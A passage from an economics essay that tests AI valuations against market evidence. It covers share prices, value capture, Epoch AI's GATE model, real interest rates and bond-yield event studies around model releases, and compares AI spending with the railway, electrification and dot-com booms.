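| SpaceX's claimed AI market | $26.5 trillion | none given | 22% |
| Anthropic's reported market | over $30 trillion | none given | 25% |

Share prices and flat capital spending both imply that AI revenue will reach about 1.5% of world output, roughly nine times its present share. Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to imagine the industry without trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. Two trillion dollars would be about 1.4% of world output in 2030, so by his forecast AI companies would reach roughly the share that investors expect in 2036 about six years earlier. His forecast calls for caution because his company was preparing to sell shares, though he was also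 explaining why he would not buy more computing power.

Acemoglu's estimate is hard to reconcile with any of these figures. AI revenue can exceed the output AI adds, because a company that replaces staff with AI pays for it with money it used to spend on wages. Wages for the tasks in his estimate come to about 2.6% of output, and AI saves 27% of them. If AI companies collected the other 73%, they would take in 1.9% of output, or $3.7 trillion in 2036, which would just cover the revenue that share prices imply. But they could collect that much only if AI replaced everyone who does those tasks, and his savings figure comes mainly from studies of people who kept their jobs and worked faster with AI. If his estimate is right, AI shares are far too expensive.

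The two largest figures are total addressable markets, meaning the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. SpaceX's share prospectus, the *S-1/A*, values the AI market at $26.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia, and attributes $22.7 trillion of that to business applications. It also warns investors not to rely unduly on such estimates. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, trace the $22.7 trillion to a measure of the whole digital economy, which includes online shopping, telephone services and card payments. They also find that the prospectus's $2.4 trillion estimate for AI infrastructure assumes chips will keep renting at their 2025 price of $3.33 an hour, down from about $8 in early 2023. At $1.75 an hour, the estimate roughly halves.

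Anthropic reportedly counts the value of all the work its models could do, which is closer to a forecast of what AI will be able to do than of any company's sales. Investors do not seem to have priced in either claim. SpaceX listed at $1.78 trillion, about 48 times its expected 2026 revenue, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026). Under the assumptions of the Anthropic example (a 12% return, a sale after ten years at 25 times profit and a 25% margin), that price implies $885 billion of revenue in 2036. That is about 3% of the $28.5 trillion that SpaceX claims for all its markets, including rockets. Nolan writes that Anthropic is reportedly aiming for sales of close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. Revenue would then have to grow 28% a year to reach the $870 billion that its first-day share price implies for 2036.

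### How much of the gain the makers keep

Value capture is the share of a technology's total benefit that its makers keep as profit. In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy from 1948 to 2001 kept about 2.2% of the benefit of their innovations as profit beyond a normal return on their investment. As competitors copied what they could and patents expired, prices fell and customers received nearly all the rest.

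Profits can test whether AI share prices fit that history, because adding up the layers' profits, unlike their revenues, counts no dollar twice. Nvidia, the two large labs and the AI part of the three big cloud providers are together worth $9.8 trillion. To justify those values in 2036, the companies would need about $1.1 trillion of yearly profit from AI. How large a share of the gain that is depends on the forecast:

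| If AI adds | The companies must keep |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (Acemoglu) | 80% of the gain |
| 15% (Goldman Sachs) | 3.8% |
| 20–30% (Musk, AI without robots) | 1.9–2.8% |
| 93–361% (Amodei) | 0.2–0.6% |
| 926% (explosive growth) | 0.06% |

If AI adds 15% to output, today's prices are roughly in line with history. The 3.8% share is higher than Nordhaus's figure, but it includes the normal return that he left out. But $9.8 trillion is a narrow count. Using the $18 trillion that all AI-related American companies may have gained since ChatGPT appeared would raise the share to about 7%, which would be unusually high. Justifying today's share prices therefore requires a large productivity gain, but not explosive growth. On the wider count, it also requires AI companies to keep a larger share of the gains than past innovators did.

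Whether 2% is a good guide for AI depends first on competition. Amodei told Patel that the industry would settle into what economists call a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and none drives the price down to cost. In the simplest version, the margin over running cost is:

Margin = 1 ÷ (N × e)

N is the number of equal firms, and e is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is 1.5, the margin is 22% with three firms and under 7% with ten. The labs must also pay for training out of that margin. If customers regard the models as interchangeable and the firms compete on price, the margin disappears even with only two firms. Amodei's argument therefore depends on the labs having few rivals and their models remaining different.

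Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken both conditions. Alex Brunicki, a venture capital investor whom Nolan interviewed, expects pressure on Anthropic's share as companies adopt specialised models built on cheaper open systems. Businesses that run these models still need chips and data centres, so open models reduce labs' profits much more than chipmakers'. Nvidia's 56% net margin shows how much of its revenue a company can keep when its product is scarce.

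Employers pay about $50 trillion a year for human work worldwide, so AI companies could earn far more than 2% by replacing it. Potlogea and Ho expect much of that sum to go to AI under full automation. But if many companies can supply AI workers, competition will push the price of those workers down towards the cost of running them, and customers will keep the difference. The lasting profits would then go to the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as chip factories, power or land, who may not be today's AI companies.

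A government that faced mass unemployment and a few enormously profitable companies might also take part of the gain, by imposing special taxes or taking the companies over. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI profits reach 2% of world output, that taxes take half, that companies founded later earn a third of the remainder, and that new share issues leave today's owners with four fifths of their companies. Today's shareholders then receive about 0.5% of world output. Together, these individually plausible deductions remove almost three quarters of the profit.

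### The chance and the share that prices allow

A market value is an average over possible futures, so it limits how likely explosive growth can be and how much of it shareholders can expect to receive:

V = p × s × k × Y ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ + (1 − p) × O

Here V is today's market value, p is the chance of explosive growth, and r is the discount rate. If explosive growth happens, Y is world output n years from now, s is the share of that output that today's shareholders receive as profit, and k is the price that buyers will then pay per dollar of profit. O is what the companies are worth today if explosive growth doesn't happen.

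If the world has five more ordinary years and then ten years of 30% annual growth, with 2% inflation, output would reach about $2,580 trillion in 2041. Profit equal to 1% of that output, valued at 25 times, would be worth $645 trillion then, or $118 trillion today at a 12% discount rate. That is twelve times the companies' current value of $9.8 trillion.

The table gives the largest share of world output that today's shareholders could expect under the formula for each probability of explosive growth. To get this upper limit, it sets O to zero, which assumes the companies would be worthless in an ordinary future.

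| Chance of explosive growth | 12% discount rate | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 23% | 78% | no limit |
| 5% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 16% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 24% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.7% |

At 12%, an investor who gives explosive growth a one-in-ten chance can expect the companies to keep at most 0.8% of output. That limit falls to 0.14% if the companies would be worth $9 trillion in a future of ordinary growth. The $9 trillion is Goldman's baseline for the extra profits of the whole American economy.

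Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, annualized, is $261 billion, or about 0.22% of world output. If it kept that share through a period of explosive growth, its $3.5 trillion market value would be fair only if the chance of such growth were under 14%, even if Nvidia were worth nothing without it. Counting the cash Nvidia would pay out along the way lowers that 14% limit further.

If the boom starts ten years later, in 2041, the limits in the 12% column nearly double, and a 10% chance of a boom corresponds to a share of at most 1.6%. A decade of discounting removes only part of a tenfold increase in relative output. If 12% is the right rate, prices therefore provide evidence about a boom in the 2040s as well as one in the next few years.

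The discount rate is the weakest part of the bound, since raising it from 12% to 30% loosens every limit about ninefold. Expectations of rapid growth should themselves raise the discount rate. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a further effect, in which households compete to own more wealth by the time transformative AI arrives, because wealth determines how much AI labour each will control. In this model, expecting such AI raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to 10–16%.

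### Epoch AI's GATE model

Some economic models suggest that the world should already be investing far more in AI than it is. *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI, describes a model in which spending on computing increases the share of work AI can do, which raises economic growth, which in turn funds more computing. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The resulting level of investment is the best for society as a whole, and can be very different from what a company would find profitable.

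Potlogea and Ho report that the planner in the default simulation invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24% of world output. The nine large cloud providers that TrendForce tracks spent about $470 billion that year, roughly a fiftieth as much. Epoch AI's looser result is that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output. The same nine companies spent about 0.8% of world output in 2026. If their spending grew by 60% a year, the rate TrendForce forecasts for 2027, it would reach 10% in about six years.

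AI that could do all human work would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, so the planner makes enormous early investments to get it sooner. Growth also speeds up long before then. In the simulations, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50–70%. This surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the remaining human tasks to hold the economy back more.

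One explanation for the gap is that investors doubt that full automation will happen. In Epoch AI's model, the planner's first-year investment falls from 24% to about 15% of world output if there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and researchers also collect only part of the benefit of their discoveries. That is still almost twenty times what the nine companies spend, so doubt explains the gap only if investors think failure is much more likely than not.

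Physical limits explain more of it. Amodei said Anthropic had not signed up for $10 trillion of computing because nobody could produce that much. He estimated that the industry was adding 10–15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and tripling the amount each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a yearly cost of $3–4.5 trillion. In the speech that 信報財經新聞 reports, Musk expected AI chips to be short of at least 15 gigawatts of power by 2027. GATE includes the cost of expanding quickly but must underestimate it, because its simulation immediately devotes a fifth of world output to AI.

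Financing limits matter because companies, unlike the planner in GATE, can go bankrupt. Amodei described a lab that could expect $1 trillion in revenue because its revenue has been growing tenfold each year. To serve that demand, it would have to order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, well in advance. If revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. A lab that fully believed its own forecast might still order much less, because revenue arriving a year late would bankrupt it, while ordering too little would only lose it some sales.

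Even with no limits on investment, private companies would invest less than the planner, because they count only the revenue they can keep. If they expected to keep 2% of the $50 trillion that employers pay for work each year, they would count only $1 trillion a year. The adjustment for researchers who collect only part of the benefit does not cover this, because it applies to research and not to spending on chips and data centres. So the world could be investing too little even while shareholders are paying too much, because extra data centres could benefit customers without earning their owners an adequate return.

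The model may be wrong. It assumes that software can do physical work without robots, and it leaves out companies' power to restrict output and keep prices high. By default, it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Other omissions, such as progress in technologies other than AI, work in the opposite direction. Epoch AI warns against reading the numbers as precise predictions, and Potlogea and Ho find it "hard to pin down the main culprit" for the gap. They still think the gap should move people somewhat towards the view that current investment is too low. But a fiftyfold gap seems better evidence that the model lacks important constraints, including several that Amodei faces when he orders computing.

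### Whether prices could register explosive growth

The argument that markets reject explosive growth is that AI companies would trade for more if investors gave such growth even a modest chance. At a 12% discount rate, a 10% chance that the companies end up with 1% of world output would alone be worth $11.8 trillion, more than the $9.8 trillion at which they trade. A fund that believed in those odds could expect to profit from buying the shares, and would keep buying until the price rose. The people closest to the technology have been selling shares. Anthropic issued about 5% of its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a poor bargain if it could win a large part of a $30 trillion market. It needed the cash for its computing contracts, but it would have got far more for the same shares if it could have persuaded investors of that future.

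The opposing argument is that higher growth need not raise share prices. If each doubling of people's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, investors require a higher return when growth is faster, and the two effects cancel out, as in the model that Wachter and Wachter use for interest rates. Nvidia's share price would then stay the same even if everyone became certain of explosive growth, as long as investors did not expect its share of the economy to change.

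Investors who expect explosive growth may also be too few to set share prices. Maresca takes his forecast dates from people who follow AI closely, and notes that the average household probably doesn't share their expectations. A fund that agreed with the forecasters would have to hold its shares for years, through falls like Nvidia's 29% in three weeks, while answering to its clients. It might also doubt that governments would let shareholders keep the gains.

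These points weaken the bound but don't remove it. Even if growth and the discount rate cancel exactly, a claim on 1% of world output from now on would be worth about 50 times its first yearly payout, or $60 trillion. With a 10% chance of explosive growth, the $9.8 trillion market value would still imply that AI companies keep at most 1.6% of output on average in that case. They keep only a few tenths of a percent today, so a future in which they took over most paid work and kept several percent of output should raise their share prices many times over, whatever happened to growth. Their current share prices are therefore strong evidence against a high chance of that future, but much weaker evidence about an explosion whose gains go to customers, governments or companies that do not yet exist.

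A government bond pays the same amount whoever profits from AI, so its interest rate can reflect expected growth regardless of what share of the gains AI companies capture. Lenders who expected explosive growth would demand higher interest even if they thought every AI company would fail.

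## Whether interest rates tell the same story

Interest rates depend on how much people want to save and how much they want to borrow. Someone who expects to earn ten times as much in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most people expected that, few would lend, and rates would rise until enough of them were willing to. People who expected humanity to die out soon would also have little reason to save, because they would not expect to live to spend the money.

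The real interest rate is the rate left after inflation. One measure of it is the yield on the US government's inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds the bond to the end. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts the thirty-year yield at 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the government resumed selling thirty-year TIPS in 2010. Buyers of ten-year TIPS accepted 2.438% on 23 July, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026), compared with a long-run ten-year average of 0.99% in YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026).

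### The link between growth and interest rates

Economists call the simplest version of the link the Ramsey rule. With a term for uncertainty added, it is:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount their own future, both because they are impatient and because they might not be alive. γ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. With a γ of 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and with a γ of 2, a quarter as much. v is the variance of growth. When growth is more uncertain, people save more in case things go badly, which pushes rates down.

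*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses an impatience of 1% and a γ of 1 as a rough benchmark. Growth of 2% a year then gives a rate of 3%, almost exactly the current thirty-year yield, while explosive growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists disagree about γ, so the table repeats the calculation, which leaves out uncertainty, for a lower and a higher value.

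| Aversion to uneven consumption (γ) | Real rate with 2% growth | Real rate with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% |

Even in the first row, explosive growth would mean an interest rate more than five times the present thirty-year yield. Ordinary uncertainty about growth could not offset this. With a γ of 1, growth would need a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points a year to bring the rate from 31% down to 3%.

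Explosive growth would also raise long-term yields long before it started, because a long bond's yield averages expected interest rates over all the years until repayment. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in 2046, the thirty-year yield would already be above 11%.

### What a chance of explosive growth adds

Few investors are certain of anything like that, and a modest probability moves yields much less than the table suggests. A bond's price, like a share's, is an average over possible futures. At a real rate of 2%, $100 due in thirty years is worth $55.21 today, and at 31% it is worth three cents. If investors give explosive growth a one-in-ten chance, the bond is worth about $49.69, a yield of 2.36%, which is only about a third of a percentage point higher than if they gave it no chance.

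Extinction has the same effect, since a payment is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. Either event would make the bond almost worthless, so a probability p of the event raises the yield by roughly −ln(1 − p) ÷ n, where n is the number of years to repayment. The table assumes that real yields would be 2% if nobody expected either event, and that the event comes well before the bond is due.

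| Chance of explosive growth or extinction | Ten-year yield | Thirty-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 28% | 10% |

An investor who sees an even chance of explosive growth within a few years should therefore expect a ten-year real yield of about 9%. The actual yield of 2.4% is strong evidence that few people with money to lend see those odds. The thirty-year yield rules out much less. Both yields were 1.6% at the end of 2022, according to *AGI and the EMH*, the essay in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument. If investors saw no chance of either event then, and AI is the only reason yields have changed since, the rise to 3.05% at thirty years implies that they now see a 35% chance of one or the other. The rise to 2.4% at ten years implies about 8%.

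AI is very unlikely to be the only reason. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, finds that shifts in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the underlying real rate in rich countries by about five percentage points over half a century. Inferring investors' beliefs about AI from a yield requires guessing what the yield would be without AI, which is the same joint-test problem.

### How closely yields have followed growth forecasts

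Chow and colleagues checked whether real rates respond to expected growth, because earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link. They attribute some of that to poor measures of expected inflation, such as forecasts built only from past inflation. Their own measure uses inflation-protected bonds where a country sells them. For other countries, they take the yield on ordinary bonds and subtract professional forecasters' inflation expectations and the cost of insuring against government default.

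They then compared these rates with ten-year growth forecasts from a survey covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, ten-year real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the measure, and by 0.53 on average. But changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. To keep out unreliable data, the economists excluded cases in which forecasters revised expected growth by more than half a point between surveys. Applying the 0.53 average to a jump in growth from 2% to 30% therefore extrapolates far beyond the changes used to estimate it.

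The 2023 draft also compares real yields with subsequent growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields came before faster growth, though the periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together, so the observations are not independent. If the American relationship is taken "far too seriously", in the draft's words, the 1.6% real yield of late 2022 implies growth of 2.6% a year over the following ten years.

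*AGI and the EMH* (2023) draws two possible conclusions from low real interest rates. If markets use information well, as the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds, transformative AI is unlikely for 30 to 50 years. If they don't, investors are badly underestimating AI, and anyone who knows better can profit by betting that real rates will rise. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a similar inference from interest rates and share prices.

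Halperin made a narrower claim more recently in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March. He said that yields are inconsistent with a strong expectation of 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty, but thought growth of 5% would be hard to detect. He attributed most of the rise in real rates since the pandemic to the fight against inflation, but thought technology companies' borrowing for data centres was probably raising them too. That borrowing can raise yields even if no lender expects anything unusual from the economy.

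### Why yields might miss a boom

Real interest rates depend on how much everyone saves, so people who expect explosive growth may be too few to move yields, just as they may be too few to set share prices. Pension funds, insurers and foreign governments hold much of the US government's debt, about $32 trillion in total at market value, and they buy it for reasons that have little to do with AI. Chow and colleagues reply that yields would rise even if households didn't expect a boom, as long as financial traders did, because the traders would sell bonds.

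Like a fund that holds AI shares, a trader who tried this might have to sit through heavy losses first. Traders usually make this bet by borrowing bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. If real yields fell by one point, from 3.05% to 2.05%, before they rose, the price of a payment due in thirty years would go up by 34%, and the trader would owe that much more. If rapid growth then pushed yields up, the gains would arrive when everyone was becoming rich and money mattered less. A trader who correctly expected extinction would profit only if other investors came to agree in time for him to spend the gains.

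The bet has made money so far, though, because the price of a payment thirty years away has fallen by about 35% since the end of 2022. Anyone who made the bet because of AI was right about the direction, but the price may have fallen for other reasons.

It is also uncertain whether people who fear extinction would save less. The best evidence concerns people's own life expectancy. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Evidence on shared dangers is much weaker. Chow and colleagues cite studies of the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War, and by their account some of the correlations with saving are positive and others negative.

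Growth also may not make future money less valuable. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) raises the objection that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects AI to produce a drug that adds thirty healthy years has good reason to save for it. People who care mostly about how they compare with their neighbours would also gain little satisfaction from a boom that made everyone richer, so they would have no reason to save less beforehand. Chow and colleagues accept that real rates might not rise in either case.

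The strongest reason yields could stay low is that the people who lend may not be the people who get rich. In Maresca's 2025 model, the race to own wealth raised interest rates, but in his later model they fall. In the later model, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The gains go to people who own risky assets. Those who hold safe bonds expect to lose their wages to AI, so they save more.

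### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi measure how bond yields change around the release of major new AI models, which avoids guessing what yields would be without AI. If investors take releases as signs of a coming boom or catastrophe, yields should rise. An early version of the paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covers releases by five labs in 2023 and 2024. It finds that yields on most government bonds were typically more than 0.1 percentage points lower three weeks after a release than three weeks before it.

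In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi extended the sample to 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With a window of three weeks on either side of each release, and after adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, falls in yields as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With six weeks on either side, the figure is 13%, too high to rule out luck.

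Their more informative test groups releases by how forecasts of general AI changed. It uses Metaculus, a website where forecasters continually update their predictions of when such a system will arrive. The median date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell around the first group (p ≈ 0.007 in the shorter window and 0.04 in the longer one) but did not change detectably around the second. In the shorter window, yields tended to fall more when a release brought the forecast date forward by more.

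If yields fall after good news, they should rise after bad news, but they didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest the bad news was not really bad. Forecasters answering a different question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, raised their probability by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "bad" releases and 1.3 around the "good" ones. Most of that evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability soon passed 95% and had little room to rise.

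The event windows also overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and each shorter window covers 31 trading days, so the average trading day that year belonged to about two windows. Separating the effects requires assuming that each release moves yields in the same way and that the effects add up. Yields still fall when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any two or three dates, but with some combinations the falls are no longer statistically significant.

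*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) extends this analysis to open-weight models, covering 24 closed and 23 open releases. The thirty-year yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after closed releases, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found, and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open releases. Inflation-protected yields moved in the same directions, but by less. Together, the 47 releases left yields roughly unchanged.

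Björkegren finds no meaningful difference by a model's quality, its country of origin or whether forecasters moved their dates. The last result fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's main finding, though their sample contains only closed models. If investors were reacting to what AI can do, yields should not move in opposite directions after open and closed releases of similar technology. Either the licence affects who benefits, or something unrelated to AI happened to coincide with the releases. The rise in yields after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, because some of his tests can't distinguish the rise from the general trend.

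### Competing explanations for the fall

In the simplest model, a fall in yields means investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes are less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year (with a γ of 2), or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or a world without scarcity by 0.098 points. The calculation can't separate extinction from a world without scarcity because bonds become worthless in both. Over 30 releases, these declines add up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability.

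Neither total is believable. Investors who began by expecting 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%. A yearly chance of 2.93% compounds to 59% over thirty years. Investors would therefore have had to believe in late 2022 that extinction or limitless abundance was more likely than not by 2052, and then abandon that belief while AI improved rapidly. The real yield was only 1.6% then, so the other factors that determine it would have had to total minus 1.3%. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large, so they turn to other models.

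Bond prices can also show that extreme futures are not the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day both become worthless in an extreme future, so if only the chance of such a future had changed, their prices would have moved by the same proportion. At long maturities the ordinary bonds gained more, which suggests that investors also lowered their inflation forecasts.

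Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that, contrary to the usual reading, yields should fall when investors expect faster growth, because growth makes the government better able to pay its debts. Tax revenue rises a little faster than incomes as households move into higher tax brackets, while most government spending hardly responds to growth. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents.

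They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth adds $1.3 trillion, or 4%, to the value of American government debt, even after allowing for higher real rates. If markets fully priced in that growth, ordinary yields would fall by about 0.7 points. The implied changes in growth are much easier to believe than in the simplest model. Björkegren estimates that the fall in Andrews and Farboodi's early sample adds up to 1.5 points, which on this account requires only about 0.2 points of extra growth.

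Other prices support the theory less well. If government debt had become safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the price of five-year insurance. Company bond yields also fell after good news, and the gap between company and government yields did not widen. An inflation-protected bond never pays more than it promises, so greater safety can't lower its yield any further once investors consider the debt perfectly safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron also warn that Congress could give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

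The third group of explanations depends on who gains from AI, as in Maresca's later model. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the asset manager PIMCO, argues that current share prices point to gains for a narrow group of owners, and that the resulting uncertainty makes other people save more. In Caballero's version, the rich save most of their gains, which also increases the supply of loans. Björkegren's result would fit this group if investors expect closed models to enrich a few labs and open models to spread the benefits. He also suggests, as one of several possibilities, that open models lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would push yields up.

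None of these effects has been large enough to determine the direction of yields. PIMCO calculates that yields rose by about one percentage point over the whole period, even though the changes around releases summed to a fall of about one point. Other factors therefore raised yields by about two points on the remaining days.

### AI shares as insurance

If AI threatens people's wages, shares in AI companies are a form of insurance, since they should rise in value if AI does lower wages. Economists call the desire to own such insurance hedging demand. A worker might reasonably buy AI shares at a price that looks too high, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to receive in claims.

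*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. If it happens, total consumption rises by half but the typical household's share of it halves, leaving the household with 25% less than before. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' rise by a fifth. The household strongly dislikes uneven consumption (γ is 4), so after its loss it values an extra dollar about three times as much. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household most needs the money.

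| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price per dollar of dividend, AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, and one in five singularities causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The premium depends on households being unable to buy the best insurance. Much of the wealth that AI will create will go to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet, so households crowd into the few listed shares. If they could buy all of these assets, most of the premium would disappear. By that logic, Anthropic's listing should have made AI insurance a little cheaper.

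The same model also implies lower interest rates, because a household that fears losing a quarter of its consumption wants safe savings too. With Chen's numbers, raising the yearly chance of a singularity from zero to 1% lowers the safe rate from 12.8% to 10.4%. Both rates are far above real-world rates, a common defect of models with such a high γ, but yields did fall around releases, as the model predicts. In the model, a fall of 0.1 points requires the yearly chance to rise by only about 0.04 points.

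Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. He points out in the preface an error in a later result about whether households would block AI development, but the price calculation above does not depend on that result. The calculation's inputs are illustrative, however. Chen did not estimate how much the typical household would lose in a singularity, and the insurance has no purpose if the household loses nothing.

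### Rising shares and falling yields

Several beliefs could raise AI share prices, and they have different effects on yields.

| Change in what investors expect | AI share prices | Real yields |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth that benefits everyone | Up or down | Up |
| Greater chance of extinction | Down | Up |
| AI companies keep more of the same output | Up | Little change |
| Safer government debt | Little change | Down |
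| Faster growth that makes most households poorer | Up | Down |

Growth that benefits everyone always raises yields, so it cannot by itself produce higher share prices and lower yields together. It raises share prices if γ is below 1, because companies' extra profits then outweigh the higher discount rate, and lowers them if γ is above 1. Only the belief in the last row produces both higher share prices and lower yields on its own.

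From late 2022 to July 2026, AI shares and real yields both rose. Yields fell in the weeks around model releases, but Andrews and Farboodi find no consistent reaction in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500. If demand for insurance had been strong enough to lower yields, it should also have raised Nvidia's shares. The evidence fits better if investors held two separate beliefs. They may have expected AI companies to earn much more, which raised those companies' shares, while heavy borrowing and the fight against inflation raised yields. Each new model may then have made investors slightly more worried about wages or slightly more confident in government finances, either of which could have lowered yields.

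In Wachter and Wachter's model, investors can be very optimistic about AI while yields barely move, because the booms are rare. With relative risk aversion (γ) of 1, a 4% yearly chance of suddenly becoming 14% richer raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point. However large the boom, a 4% chance of it could add at most four points. Investors require about three further points of return on shares, because shares gain most when people are already rich and value extra money least.

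In Chen's model, households are poorer when AI takes off, so they accept a lower return on the same shares. A given share price therefore implies less future revenue in Chen's model than in the other. At the 12% return assumed earlier, Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion implies $870 billion of revenue in 2036. If investors accept 8% because the shares act as insurance, the figure falls to about $605 billion. If AI booms make everyone richer and investors therefore want 15.5%, it rises to about $1.18 trillion.

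## How the boom compares with railways, electricity and the dot-com years

Nobody yet knows whether AI revenue will reach the trillions that investors and builders are counting on. The railway, electricity and dot-com booms are over, so an analyst can calculate the revenue that valuations and capital spending implied in each one and compare it with the revenue that arrived.

### What counts as a bubble

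A bubble is a price above the present value of any cash flows that buyers can reasonably expect. The definition depends on what buyers could have known when they paid, so a later loss does not prove that there was a bubble. Wang and Chen split the price into two parts:

P = F + B

F is the present value of the expected cash flows. B is the bubble, which buyers pay for only because they expect to resell it, so it has to grow at the return they demand. If it might burst, it has to grow faster still:

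Yearly growth of the bubble = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − h) − 1

Here r is the return buyers demand, and h is the chance that the bubble bursts within the year and becomes worthless. With a 12% return and a 10% chance of bursting, the bubble must grow by 24% a year for as long as it lasts. A bubble of $100 then reaches $298 after five years, compared with $176 if it could never burst. Price growth can therefore speed up even when every buyer knows a crash is possible.

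A risky bet that fails can look like a bubble afterwards. Suppose a young company has a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Leaving aside the time investors must wait, $1 billion is a fair price, yet nine times out of ten the buyers lose everything. One such failure is weak evidence that they overpaid. If only two of a hundred such companies succeeded, that would be much stronger evidence.

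Overbuilding can lose investors a lot of money and still benefit other people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a railway costs £10 million to build and earns £300,000 a year after running costs. Investors who want 5% a year would pay only £6 million for it, so the shareholders who built it have lost £4 million. Passengers and shippers meanwhile save £1 million a year compared with coaches and canals, which is worth £20 million at the same rate. The country is therefore £16 million better off, even after the shareholders' loss. Whether this was also a bubble depends on whether the shareholders could have foreseen how little the line would earn.

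### Spending as a share of the economy

Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft compares planned American spending on AI data centres, their power supply and their computers with four earlier booms. The last column adds up each boom's yearly shares of output, giving its total spending as a share of one year's output.

| American boom | Years | Average share of GDP a year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
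|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 62% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 6% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 22% |

AI spending takes the largest share of the economy per year, but railway building lasted 26 years and took almost three times as much of the economy in total. Electrification took about as much as planned AI spending, but over 21 years instead of eight. Factories took until about 1930 to reorganize around electric motors, so power companies' spending and their customers' habits could change together. The companies building AI are counting on customers to adjust more than twice as fast.

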